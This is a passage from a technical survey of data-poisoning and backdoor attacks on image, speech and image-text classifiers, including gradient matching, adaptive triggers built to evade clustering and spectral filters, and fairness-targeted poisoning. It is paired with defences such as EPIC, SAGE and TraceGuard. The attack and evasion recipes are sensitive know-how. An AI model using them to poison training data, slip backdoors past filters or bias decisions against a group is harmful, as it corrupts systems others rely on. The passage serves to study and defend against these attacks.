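Feature collision works much less well if the victim trains every layer, because the feature extractor changes too. Shafahi and colleagues tried it on a small CIFAR-10 network, using one poisoned frog image to target an airplane image. Training changed the earlier layers until the poison's features were back among those of other frogs, while the target's features stayed among those of other airplanes. The final decision boundary hardly moved. Training on the correctly labelled poison had corrected the flaw in the feature extractor that the collision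 exploited.

To overcome this, they made 50 poisons from varied base images and first blended a faint copy of the target into each one:

$$x_b \leftarrow 0.3\, x_t + 0.7\, x_b$$

Blending the target into the poisons gave them visible content in common, which made the two harder to separate. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the base class was "dog". With frogs as poisons and airplanes as targets, it succeeded 53% of the time for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% for those the model was least certain about. However, a 30% blend can change a colour value by as much as 76. Shafahi and colleagues judged that a reviewer would often miss this in such small images, though a 50% blend was noticeable.

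### Gradient matching

If an attacker could add the target itself with the wrong label, such as a picture of an otter labelled "Labrador", ordinary training would teach the model the error. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a way to imitate this with correctly labelled pictures of Labradors. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the mislabelled otter would produce, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the $i$-th poison:

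$$g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_t), \text{Labrador}\big), \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), \text{Labrador}\big)$$

The attacker adjusts the pixel changes $\delta_i$, within a fixed limit, to minimise

$$B = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot \sum_i g_i}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert \sum_i g_i \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The objective does not depend on the gradients' lengths, because these change greatly during training and no set of poisons could match them throughout.

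Suppose a model has only two parameters and $g_t = (3, 4)$. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the training data. This changes the loss on the mislabelled otter by about $-\eta\, g_t \cdot g$. The following table shows the effect of a step with $\eta = 0.01$ for four possible combined gradients of the poisons, all of length 5.

| Poisons' combined gradient | Cosine similarity | $B$ | Change in the loss for "Labrador" on the otter |
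|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 2 | +0.25 |

In the first row, every training step that helps the model fit the poisons also brings it closer to misclassifying the otter as a Labrador. In the last row, training on the poisons makes that error less likely.

No single poison has to match the target gradient $g_t$. If $g_t$ is (3, 4), two poisons with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4) have cosine similarities to it of only 0.6 and 0.8, but their sum matches it exactly. The poisons also don't have to outweigh the clean data in every direction. If the clean images contribute (−2, −1), the total is (1, 3). Its dot product with $g_t$ is 15, which is positive, so the step still reduces the loss on the wrong answer.

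Geiping and colleagues proved that if the training steps are small enough, and the gradient of the whole training set stays aligned with $g_t$ from some point in training onwards, then the loss on the wrong answer keeps falling until small changes to the parameters no longer reduce it. The alignment condition is hard to meet because the attacker optimises alignment for only one set of parameters, taken from a trained surrogate. In their measurements, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

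The attacker repeats the optimisation from eight random starting points and keeps the poisons with the lowest $B$. At every step, the attacker also randomly crops, shifts or flips the poisons, as many victims do to their training images. In one test without this precaution, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim made such changes. The precaution raised it to 91%.

### Results on small and large datasets

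The table compares the main results of the two studies. The pixel limit is the largest permitted change to any colour value, and "from scratch" means the victim starts with an untrained network.

| Attack | Data and training | Poisons | Pixel limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Dogs and fish, final layer only | 1 (0.06%) | 2 | 100% |
| Feature collision with blending | CIFAR-10, all layers of a pretrained network | 50 (0.1%) | None | About 60% |
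| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 500 (1%) | 16 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 500 (1%) | 8 | 45% |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet, from scratch | About 640 (0.05%) | 8 | 80% |

Geiping and colleagues describe their attack as the first to cause a targeted error in modern networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The 80% success rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten attacks with one training run each. Crafting the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor. They calculate that the earlier *MetaPoison* attack would have taken more than 500 days.

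The advantage of gradient matching came from its objective. When Geiping and colleagues used the feature collision objective in the same procedure to attack ResNet-18, a common image network, the success rate was 1.25%, compared with 90% for gradient matching. Gradient matching was less successful against Google's commercial training service, whose model the researchers couldn't inspect. With 0.1% of ImageNet poisoned and a pixel limit of 32, the intended wrong label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all five.

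In another test, all 2,000 poisons came from one CIFAR-10 class and made up 40% of its 5,000 images. A filter that looks for outliers in feature space removed 500 images from the class, of which 248 were poisons. Random removal would have caught about 200.

### Adversarial examples as training data

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used small pixel changes for an indiscriminate attack. They trained a surrogate model on clean data and turned every training image into an adversarial example against it, keeping the original labels. The surrogate stays fixed while the poisons are made, which avoids the two-level problem of optimising the images while retraining the model on them. When each pixel value could change by at most 8 out of 255, a new ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images classified only 6.25% of normal test images correctly,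 compared with 94.56% after clean training and 10% for random guessing. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy only to 90.52%. The attack was about as damaging to most of the other network types they tried.

On ImageNet, the same attack reduced accuracy from 67% to 37%. A second version paired each class with a fixed wrong class and altered all of its images so that the surrogate would classify them as the wrong class, which reduced accuracy to 1.45%.

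These experiments support the idea that an altered image of a dog contains faint cat patterns, which the victim's model then learns to associate with the label "dog". The victim's networks fitted the poisons almost perfectly, so these had not simply prevented learning. A network trained on dog images altered to look like cats classified real cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues replaced each poison's label with the class that the surrogate predicted for it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

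The attack needs control of nearly all the training data. When a tenth of the images were clean, the victim's accuracy was 85.3%, higher than the 82.3% from training on the clean tenth alone. When half were clean, accuracy was 92.2% with the poisons and 92.5% without them. An outsider who can alter 1% of a dataset therefore gains almost nothing. The method suits someone who controls a whole collection, such as a social media company that wants to make its users' photographs useless to scrapers.

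Victims can undo much of the damage with adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the images during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly anyway. This restored accuracy to 83%, but it needs much more computation and lowers accuracy on clean data. *ECLIPSE* (2024) instead uses a diffusion model to clean the images. It reportedly performed well even against an adaptive attack by someone who knew the structure of that model.

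### The same attacks under common conditions

Researchers had tested targeted attacks on different networks, with different pixel limits, and often on only one pair of classes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated the original conditions, then changed them one at a time, running 100 trials for each test.

Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time under conditions close to the original ones. When the victim used a more common optimisation method and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, it succeeded 51% of the time. Against a type of network the attacker hadn't prepared for, it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Flipping the target image from left to right reduced the success rate to 7%, which suggests that the attack would rarely work on a physical object seen from a new angle. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from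 88% to 19% with the same change in training method.

Some poisons also did not meet the clean-label standard. Without a strict pixel limit, feature collision turned one cat into an unrecognisable image. Convex Polytope, which allowed pixel values to change by up to 25.5, produced a very noisy airplane. Every attack weakened when Schwarzschild and colleagues lowered the limit to 8.

They then proposed a common benchmark with that limit. Its transfer learning test uses 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, including 25 poisons, and a feature extractor trained on different data. Its other test trains networks from scratch on all 50,000 images, including 500 poisons, and averages the results for three types of network, only one of which the attacker knows.

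| Attack | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% |

Gradient matching was the only one of these attacks that posed much of a threat to networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, however, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that success rates can vary with the size of the dataset even when the share of poisons is constant, so two attacks that each poison 1% of their data are not necessarily comparable.

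Attack success can vary widely between targets, even under identical conditions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images, trying each of the nine wrong answers. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate was 79%. Of the attacks, 59% worked in all eight training runs, and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of those runs.

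Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would be hard without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes classified correctly most often, compared with 94% on the 50 classified correctly least often. Some of the easy targets hardly needed an attack, which may account for part of the gap. Across all ten classes, a clean model already gave the attacker's chosen answer in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations. The method did not predict difficulty consistently on TinyImageNet.

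### Removing examples with isolated gradients

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) proposed a defence called EPIC that looks for poisons during training. They had removed different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons and found that about 8% of the poisons were enough for the attack to succeed. They argue that only a few base images can change enough, within the pixel limit, to imitate the target's gradient closely. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their class. Because the poisons start from different images and their gradients follow different paths, the gradients also stay far from one another.

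EPIC uses this isolation as follows:

1. The victim trains normally for 10 to 30 passes through the data.
2. Within each class, the victim chooses a set of representatives whose gradients are together as close as possible to those of all the other examples.
3. The victim assigns every example to the representative with the nearest gradient, and removes any representative that has no example but itself.
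4. The victim continues training and repeats steps 2 and 3 at intervals.

Suppose the gradients of six images in a class are single numbers, 0, 1, 3, 9, 10 and 25, and the victim chooses three representatives. The best choice is 1, either 9 or 10, and 25. The image with gradient 25 represents only itself, so EPIC removes it.

The table gives the results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 8. The first column is the share of the data that the victim chooses as representatives.

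| Representatives | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

Choosing more representatives stops slightly more attacks but lowers accuracy by several points, because EPIC also removes unusual clean images. In transfer learning, EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. It added at most about half an hour to 78 minutes of training. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) still described EPIC as the state of the art in detecting clean-label poisons.

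An attacker who knows about EPIC could try to make effective poisons with similar gradients. If a second poison in the example had a gradient of 26, it would form a pair with the one at 25, and EPIC would keep both. Koh and colleagues' poisoned emails also evaded the nearest-neighbour filter by clustering. Clustering is harder here because the poisons must stay close together while the network changes. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman argue that optimising poisons for this would take too much computation and might weaken them. They add that choosing similar base images isn't enough, but leave open whether a more careful choice would work. Their main experiments used existing attacks that did not account for EPIC, so EPIC's resistance to an adaptive attack is uncertain.

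### What a 2026 retest found

Han and colleagues retested EPIC with 20 poisoned datasets for each setting. When changes to each pixel were limited to 16, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 95% to 5%. But it removed about 20,200 of the 50,000 training images, including only about 60 of the 500 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200 poisons.

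This result is compatible with the theory behind EPIC. If only 8% of the poisons matter, that is about 40 poisons, and the 60 that EPIC removed could include nearly all of them. But Han and colleagues didn't report which poisons were effective, and their other results suggest that the models with a defence may have trained under different conditions, which could also have weakened the attack. The nearest-neighbour check removed only 225 images, or 0.5% of the data, which should hardly affect accuracy. Yet accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, and the attack's success rate fell to 10%. In Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman's tests with a lower pixel limit and shorter training, the same check reduced the success rate only from 25% to 21%.

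The two studies' results also differ on TinyImageNet. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman found that EPIC reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 40% to zero, based on ten datasets. Han and colleagues found that the rate was 30% both with and without EPIC, and that accuracy fell by about six points with it.

Han and colleagues proposed a defence of their own, SAGE, for a victim who has already confirmed a few poisons. In the main tests, the victim has two confirmed poisons and 20 images confirmed as clean, two from each class. A feature extractor trained on other data measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between each remaining image $i$ and each confirmed image $j$, and SAGE calculates

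$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes every image that scores at least 0.5.

For every targeted attack on CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. After the removal, gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time, though the doubt about training conditions applies to this figure too. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poisons, but Bullseye Polytope's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

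Confirming the first two poisons may be the hardest part. If reviewers recognise at most 14% of poisons and 1% of the images are poisoned, they would need to inspect at least 1,400 images on average to find two. Reviewers investigating a suspicious error might find them sooner.

An attacker could also try to make the poisons less alike. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both confirmed poisons and 0.4 to all 20 clean images. Its score is 0.94, so SAGE removes it. If the attacker can reduce the 0.9 to 0.5, the score falls to 0.21 and SAGE keeps the image. Han and colleagues discuss such an attacker, but they tested only existing attacks, which were not designed to evade SAGE.

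## Backdoors made to resemble clean data inside the network

In early backdoor attacks, the poisoned images usually formed a group in feature space apart from the clean images of the target class, as He and colleagues found with randomly chosen images. A likely reason is that the network recognises real airplanes by features such as wings but recognises a frog labelled "airplane" by its trigger patch, so it represents the two differently. Researchers call this separation latent separability. A victim can use it to look for poisons without knowing the trigger, but an attacker who knows about it can try to weaken it.

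### Activation clustering

Activation clustering looks for this separate group directly. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, designed it for victims who have no trusted data:

1. The victim trains a network on the unchecked data.
2. The victim runs every training example through the network and records the outputs of its last hidden layer.
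3. For each label separately, the victim compresses these outputs to ten numbers per example and uses k-means to split the examples into two clusters.
4. The victim decides whether either cluster consists of poisons.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to judge whether the clusters indicate poisoning. One compares the clusters' sizes, since clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while most poisoned classes split into one large and one small cluster. Another uses the silhouette score, which is high when examples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. The score ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones, so no threshold separated them perfectly.

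The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the examples in that cluster. Its predictions matched the recorded labels for at most 5% of the examples when they were poisoned and at least 57% when they were clean.

When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the sevens, eights and nines into one varied class. They saw no obvious way for an attacker who controlled only the data to evade it, but called for further work.

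### Spectral signatures

A group of poisons also changes how a class varies. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) measures this with the same kind of score as Sever, but computes it separately for each label and uses positions in feature space instead of gradients. An example's score is its squared distance from the class average along the direction in which the class varies most. The victim removes the highest-scoring examples from each class. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons expected in a class. The victim then retrains on the remaining data.

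Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poison, and the centres of the clean and poisoned groups differ by the vector $\Delta$. The covariance matrix, which records the variance in every direction, is then

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance along the line between the two centres. If it adds enough, that line becomes the leading direction and the poisoned samples get high scores.

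For example, suppose a class has two features, A and B. The clean examples have a mean of zero in both, with a variance of 4 in A and 1 in B. The poisoned examples have the same variances, but their mean is shifted by $d$ in B.

| Poison share | Shift $d$ | Variance in A | Variance in B | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 4 | 6.76 | B |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 3.25 | A |
| 1% | 8 | 4 | 1.63 | A |
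| 1% | 20 | 4 | 4.96 | B |

In the first row, the class average in B is 0.8. A poison at the centre of its group scores $7.2^2 = 51.8$, while a clean example at the centre of the clean group scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$. In the second row, the poisons are still five standard deviations from the clean average in B, but the filter scores examples along A, where the two groups look alike. An attacker can therefore evade the filter by keeping the shift small or the poisons few, without making the poisons identical to clean data.

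Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. Some threshold along the leading direction then separates all but a small share of each group. In the example with 10% poison, the second condition requires a shift of at least 15.5. The method already works at a shift of 8, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

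On CIFAR-10, adding poisoned car images to the "cat" class raised the leading singular value, which measures variation along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second singular value rose only from 892 to 1,031. The filter left at most seven of 500 poisoned images in any test with the main network. With 250 poisoned images, it left up to 57, in the run where the backdoor was weakest before filtering. After retraining, the attack success rate was within two percentage points of a clean model's.

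### Weakening the trigger's signal

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can avoid this separation. They suggested that it may occur because the network learns a trigger signal strong enough to overpower everything else in the image, or because it learns a separate rule for the trigger that ignores the rest of the image. Their attacks use two methods to try to prevent both.

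The attacker puts the trigger on some extra images but keeps their correct labels. The network then can't predict the target class from the trigger alone and has to combine it with the image's content. These cover images are also poisoned, but their labels pass review.

Second, the attacker uses weakened or partial triggers in training and varies them between poisons, which scatters the poisons in feature space. The attacker uses the full trigger only later, on inputs the model is meant to misclassify. Its greater strength makes up for some of the effect lost to the cover images.

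Qi and colleagues tested a blended trigger and a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, each with 150 mislabelled poisons. The blended attack also used about 150 cover images and the patch attack about 300. The four filters were activation clustering, spectral signatures and two later methods, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn tests whether a class is better described as one group or two. SPECTRE rescales the data before looking for a leading direction, so that large natural variation is less likely to hide the poisons. The first results column in the table gives the average over six earlier attacks.

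| Filter | Poisons caught, earlier attacks | Poisons caught, adaptive blend | Poisons caught, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| SCAn | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 99% | 7% | 0% |

The blended attack succeeded 76.5% of the time without a defence and 62% to 78% of the time after filtering. The patch attack succeeded 97.5% of the time without a defence and at least 93% after filtering. SPECTRE's results are the clearest evidence that the adaptation worked, because SPECTRE had caught at least 96% of the poisons in each of the six earlier attacks. Activation clustering had already missed all the poisons in two of those attacks, so its failure here is weaker evidence.

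Hiding the poisons made the blended attack weaker. The next table shows the results when Qi and colleagues varied the number of cover images and kept the number of mislabelled poisons at 150.

| Cover images | Success with no filter | Poisons caught by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 67% | 9% |
| 50 | 87% | 45% | 29% |
| 150 | 77% | 7% | 69% |
| 450 | 57% | 0% | 63% |

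Cover images were not enough by themselves. When the attacker used the same full trigger in training and afterwards, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time without a filter and 33% after SPECTRE. Reducing the number of poisons was not enough either, because SPECTRE removed 84% of the poisons in an ordinary blended attack that used only 50.

The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled poisons, because the network then learned a strong trigger signal despite the cover images. Even with few poisons, Qi and colleagues still found a difference between poisoned and clean images when they used the true poison labels to draw the best boundary between them, but a victim doesn't have those labels. A careful label review would still catch the mislabelled poisons, and people could see the patches more easily than the blended trigger.

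### Failures without an adaptive attacker

These filters can fail even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested both on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned examples. Spectral signatures scored a random poisoned example above a random clean one only about 54.5% of the time, when chance would be 50%. The study links the first failure to a rule that flags only clusters below a certain size, but does not explain the second.

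If the 10% refers to the whole training set and all the poisons carry one label, they would make up about half of that class. That could explain both results, because neither cluster would look small, and the class average would lie about halfway between the two clusters, giving them similar scores. In the earlier example with a shift of 8, a typical poison and a typical clean example would both score 16.

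Other failures depend on the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, can leave poisoned and clean images poorly separated. Spectral signatures caught none of the poisons from the clean-label attack in *Checkerboard* (2026) on CIFAR-10 and flagged 15% of the clean images. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found that the poisons from one attack on language models that process speech formed no apparent cluster.

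### Clustering without the labels

A victim can also use a feature space that the poisoned labels haven't influenced. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on a system that recognises spoken commands. They trained a separate network on the recordings without their labels, grouped its representations into 1,000 clusters, and removed every recording whose label was not the most common one in its cluster. They then used the remaining data to refine the representations and repeated the clustering.

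In the main attack, the attacker added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings of miscellaneous words and labelled them "left". When a network learns without labels, nothing connects the clap with that command, so a poisoned recording tends to stay near others that sound like it, which have a different label. The filter removed 99.7% of the poisons and 5.5% of the clean recordings, and cut the attack success rate from 99.75% to 0.25%. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisons and 43% of the clean recordings, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, because about 1,600 poisons remained and a few dozen were enough to raise the success rate sharply. Activation clustering removed only 4% of the poisons.

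Thebaud and colleagues also varied the trigger's volume, position and type, and the classes involved. Their filter removed over 98% of the poisons in nine of eleven attacks and never removed more than 8% of the clean data. Small differences in the share of poisons removed could matter a lot. With a bark as the trigger, the filter removed 97.6% of the poisons, but the remaining 130 or so still gave the attack a 22% success rate.

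The researchers varied the attack, but they did not test an adaptive attacker, who would design it to evade the filter. Even so, the filter failed when the clap was at 50% of its original volume instead of 10%. It removed only 0.02% of the poisons, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. This was probably because the loud clap dominated the representations, so the poisons clustered together and "left" became the majority label in their clusters. An attacker who knew the method could deliberately choose a loud trigger, although a person listening to the recordings would notice it more easily.

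### Combining several signals

Each of these methods assumes something about how poisons differ from clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that this is unavoidable, because detecting backdoor poisons is not a well-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026, tries to use properties that an attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. A small group of poisons has to push the model in a common direction, so the poisons usually share something, such as a phrase or an unusual link between certain images and words.

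TraceGuard checks a collection of captioned images for six traces of such links. It uses public image and text models, so the victim can filter the data before training any model.

- Two features measure neighbour support. One takes the images most similar to an example's image and checks whether their captions resemble its caption. The other starts from similar captions and compares the images.
- Neighbour disagreement compares the examples reached by moving from image neighbours to text neighbours with those reached in the reverse order.
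- The support gap measures how much similarity an example loses when the comparison with its neighbours switches from images to text, or from text to images.
- Text frequency records how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the whole collection.
- Erasure gain measures whether deleting one phrase makes the caption fit the captions of similar images better.

The filter combines these features into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in their top 10%. The average count over the whole collection is 0.5. For a candidate set $S$, let $c(S)$ be the average count inside the set minus the average outside it. The filter orders the examples by one ranking and chooses the share $p$ to take from the top by maximising

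$$p\,\big(c(S) - 2\big)$$

Suppose the count averages 4.5 in the top 2% of examples, 4 in the top 5%, and 2.5 in the top 10%. The formula gives 0.042, 0.084 and 0.022, so the filter starts with the top 5%. It can then replace this set with a related one, such as all examples that contain an uncommon phrase found in many of the top 5%.

Across the 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard caught on average about twice as many poisons as the best competing filter, which caught 46.9% and discarded 23% of clean examples. In five of the attacks, Li and colleagues averaged the six features into one ranking instead of keeping separate rankings, and removed the same number of examples. Attack success after filtering was then 24% to 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for the full method.

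They also tested whether an attacker can escape detection by hiding only one kind of evidence. The attacker adapted the images, varied the wording across four alternative phrasings, or did both. The table gives the share of poisons caught, followed by the attack success rate without a filter.

| Attack | Original | Images adapted | Wording adapted | Both adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 100% / 87% | 99.7% / 9% | 100% / 87% | 1% / 8% |
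| MP-Nav | 100% / 94% | 75% / 4% | 100% / 95% | 80% / 3% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 100% / 26% | 17% / 15% | 24% / 17% | 24% / 19% |

For BadCLIP++, hiding one kind of evidence did not work, and hiding both made the attack almost completely ineffective. For the Text-Guided Backdoor, either change let most of the poisons evade detection, and the attack kept more than half of its original success rate. Its results varied a lot between training runs, so the differences between its adapted versions are uncertain. The results support the idea behind TraceGuard for two of the three attacks.

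The filter's performance also depended on the version of CLIP it used, a public model that represents images and text in one feature space. When Li and colleagues replaced the default version with another, the share of BadCLIP++ poisons caught fell from 100% to 1%. Mixing attacks also weakened the filter. In collections containing four attacks, it caught less than 1% of the poisons from BadCLIP++ but at least 90% of those from each of the other three.

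### Poisons with little effect on curvature

All these results come from experiments, which can't show whether some poisons must always leave a trace. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses a different trace mathematically: the curvature of the model's loss as the input changes. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, an idealised model of very wide neural networks. It predicts a number for an input $x$ from its similarity to each training example:

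$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as the distance between inputs grows, at a rate set by the length $\ell$. Training fits the weights $\alpha_i$ with regularisation strength $\lambda$.

The theorem makes two further assumptions. The $m$ poisons are almost identical and share the label $y_t$, and at the triggered test input they account for nearly all of the change in both the prediction and its slope. Let $r$ be the distance from that input to the poisons. The poisons then change the prediction by

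$$\Delta f = y_t\, e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + m}$$

and produce a spike in the curvature of size

$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

If $r$ is much smaller than $\ell$, the change in the prediction stays large while the spike shrinks towards zero. Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. For example, with $y_t = 1$, $\ell = 1$, $n\lambda = 1$ and nine poisons:

| Distance $r$ | Change in prediction | Curvature spike |
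|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00008 |

A victim who searches for such spikes would miss the poisons once the spike is smaller than the curvature of clean data. A linear model has no equivalent regime, because its spike is always proportional to the squared change in the prediction.

Granziol describes these poisons as provably invisible to spectral detection, where "spectral" refers to the curvature of the loss at an input. Spectral signatures instead measure how representations vary across a class, so the theorem doesn't show that spectral signatures or activation clustering would miss the poisons. The formula for the spike also covers only one of the two terms in the curvature, leaving out the prediction error multiplied by the curvature of $f$. The omitted term doesn't point towards the trigger, but in the example with $r = 0.1$ it is about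 0.09 in nearly every direction, more than ten times the spike, if the clean data contribute nothing and the error is measured against the target label.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that real networks come close to the near-clone regime in feature space. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average position of triggered images from each of the nine other classes was 1.1 to 1.8 units from the centre of the target class, compared with 5.1 to 6.2 for clean images of the same classes. In deep networks, attacks also began to work at a lower share of poisoned data than was needed for the trigger to appear in the main direction of curvature. The size of this gap depended on the trigger. A trigger that slightly warps the whole image is harder for people to see than a small mark, but it produced a visible grid pattern in that direction with only 0.1% of the data poisoned.

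## Poisoning a classifier so that it treats groups unequally

An attacker may want a model to harm one group of people, and the damage can easily go unnoticed in a check of overall accuracy. Suppose a model makes decisions about 1,000 people, 900 in one group and 100 in another, and has a 5% error rate for each group. If poisoning raises the smaller group's error rate to 25%, the model makes 70 errors instead of 50, so its overall error rate rises only from 5% to 7%. If the larger group's error rate also falls to about 2.8%, the overall rate stays at 5%.

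*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) and *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) describe poisoning attacks meant to make a classifier treat groups unequally. Both studies used classifiers trained on tables of personal records. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to profit from biased credit decisions, or to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair.

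### Two measures of disparity

Demographic parity requires a model to give favourable decisions to the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires the share of qualified people it approves to be the same in each group, and likewise the share of unqualified people.

The following table shows a model's loan decisions on 100 applicants from each of two groups, before and after a hypothetical attack.

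| | Group A, before | Group B, before | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 40 |
| Approved, would not repay | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| All approvals | 58 | 42 | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Before the attack, the model meets equalised odds, because in both groups it approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. It doesn't meet demographic parity, because a larger share of group A would repay. The attack widens the gap between the groups' approval rates from 16 to 40 percentage points. It also creates a 25-point gap in the approval rate among those who would repay, and another of the same size among those who would not.

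The model still makes ten wrong decisions in each group, so even comparing accuracy by group wouldn't reveal the change. All its errors in group A now come from lending to people who won't repay, and all its errors in group B come from refusing people who would.

### Disparity as the attacker's objective

In the two-level formulation, the attacker only has to change the score $A$. Solans and colleagues start from the ratio of the two groups' approval rates. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, this ratio should be at least 0.8. In the example it falls from 0.72 to 0.43. But the ratio changes only when a decision flips, which makes it hard to optimise by small steps, so they maximise a smoother substitute:

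$$A = \sum_{i \in U} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), +1\big) + \lambda \sum_{j \in P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j), -1\big)$$

Here $U$ and $P$ are the unprivileged and privileged people in a clean validation set, $+1$ is the favourable decision, and $\lambda$ compensates for the groups' different sizes. The formula does not use the true labels. The attacker's objective improves whenever the model moves towards refusing an unprivileged person or approving a privileged one.

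The attacker then adjusts the features of each poisoned example by gradient steps, keeping every value within the range found in the training data. The attacker starts from random examples with flipped labels because a point that the model already classifies correctly may have a gradient of almost zero and would never move.

Mehrabi and colleagues instead add a disparity term to the ordinary error:

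$$A = L_{\text{error}} + \lambda\, q(1-q)\,\big(\bar d_{\text{adv}} - \bar d_{\text{dis}}\big)$$

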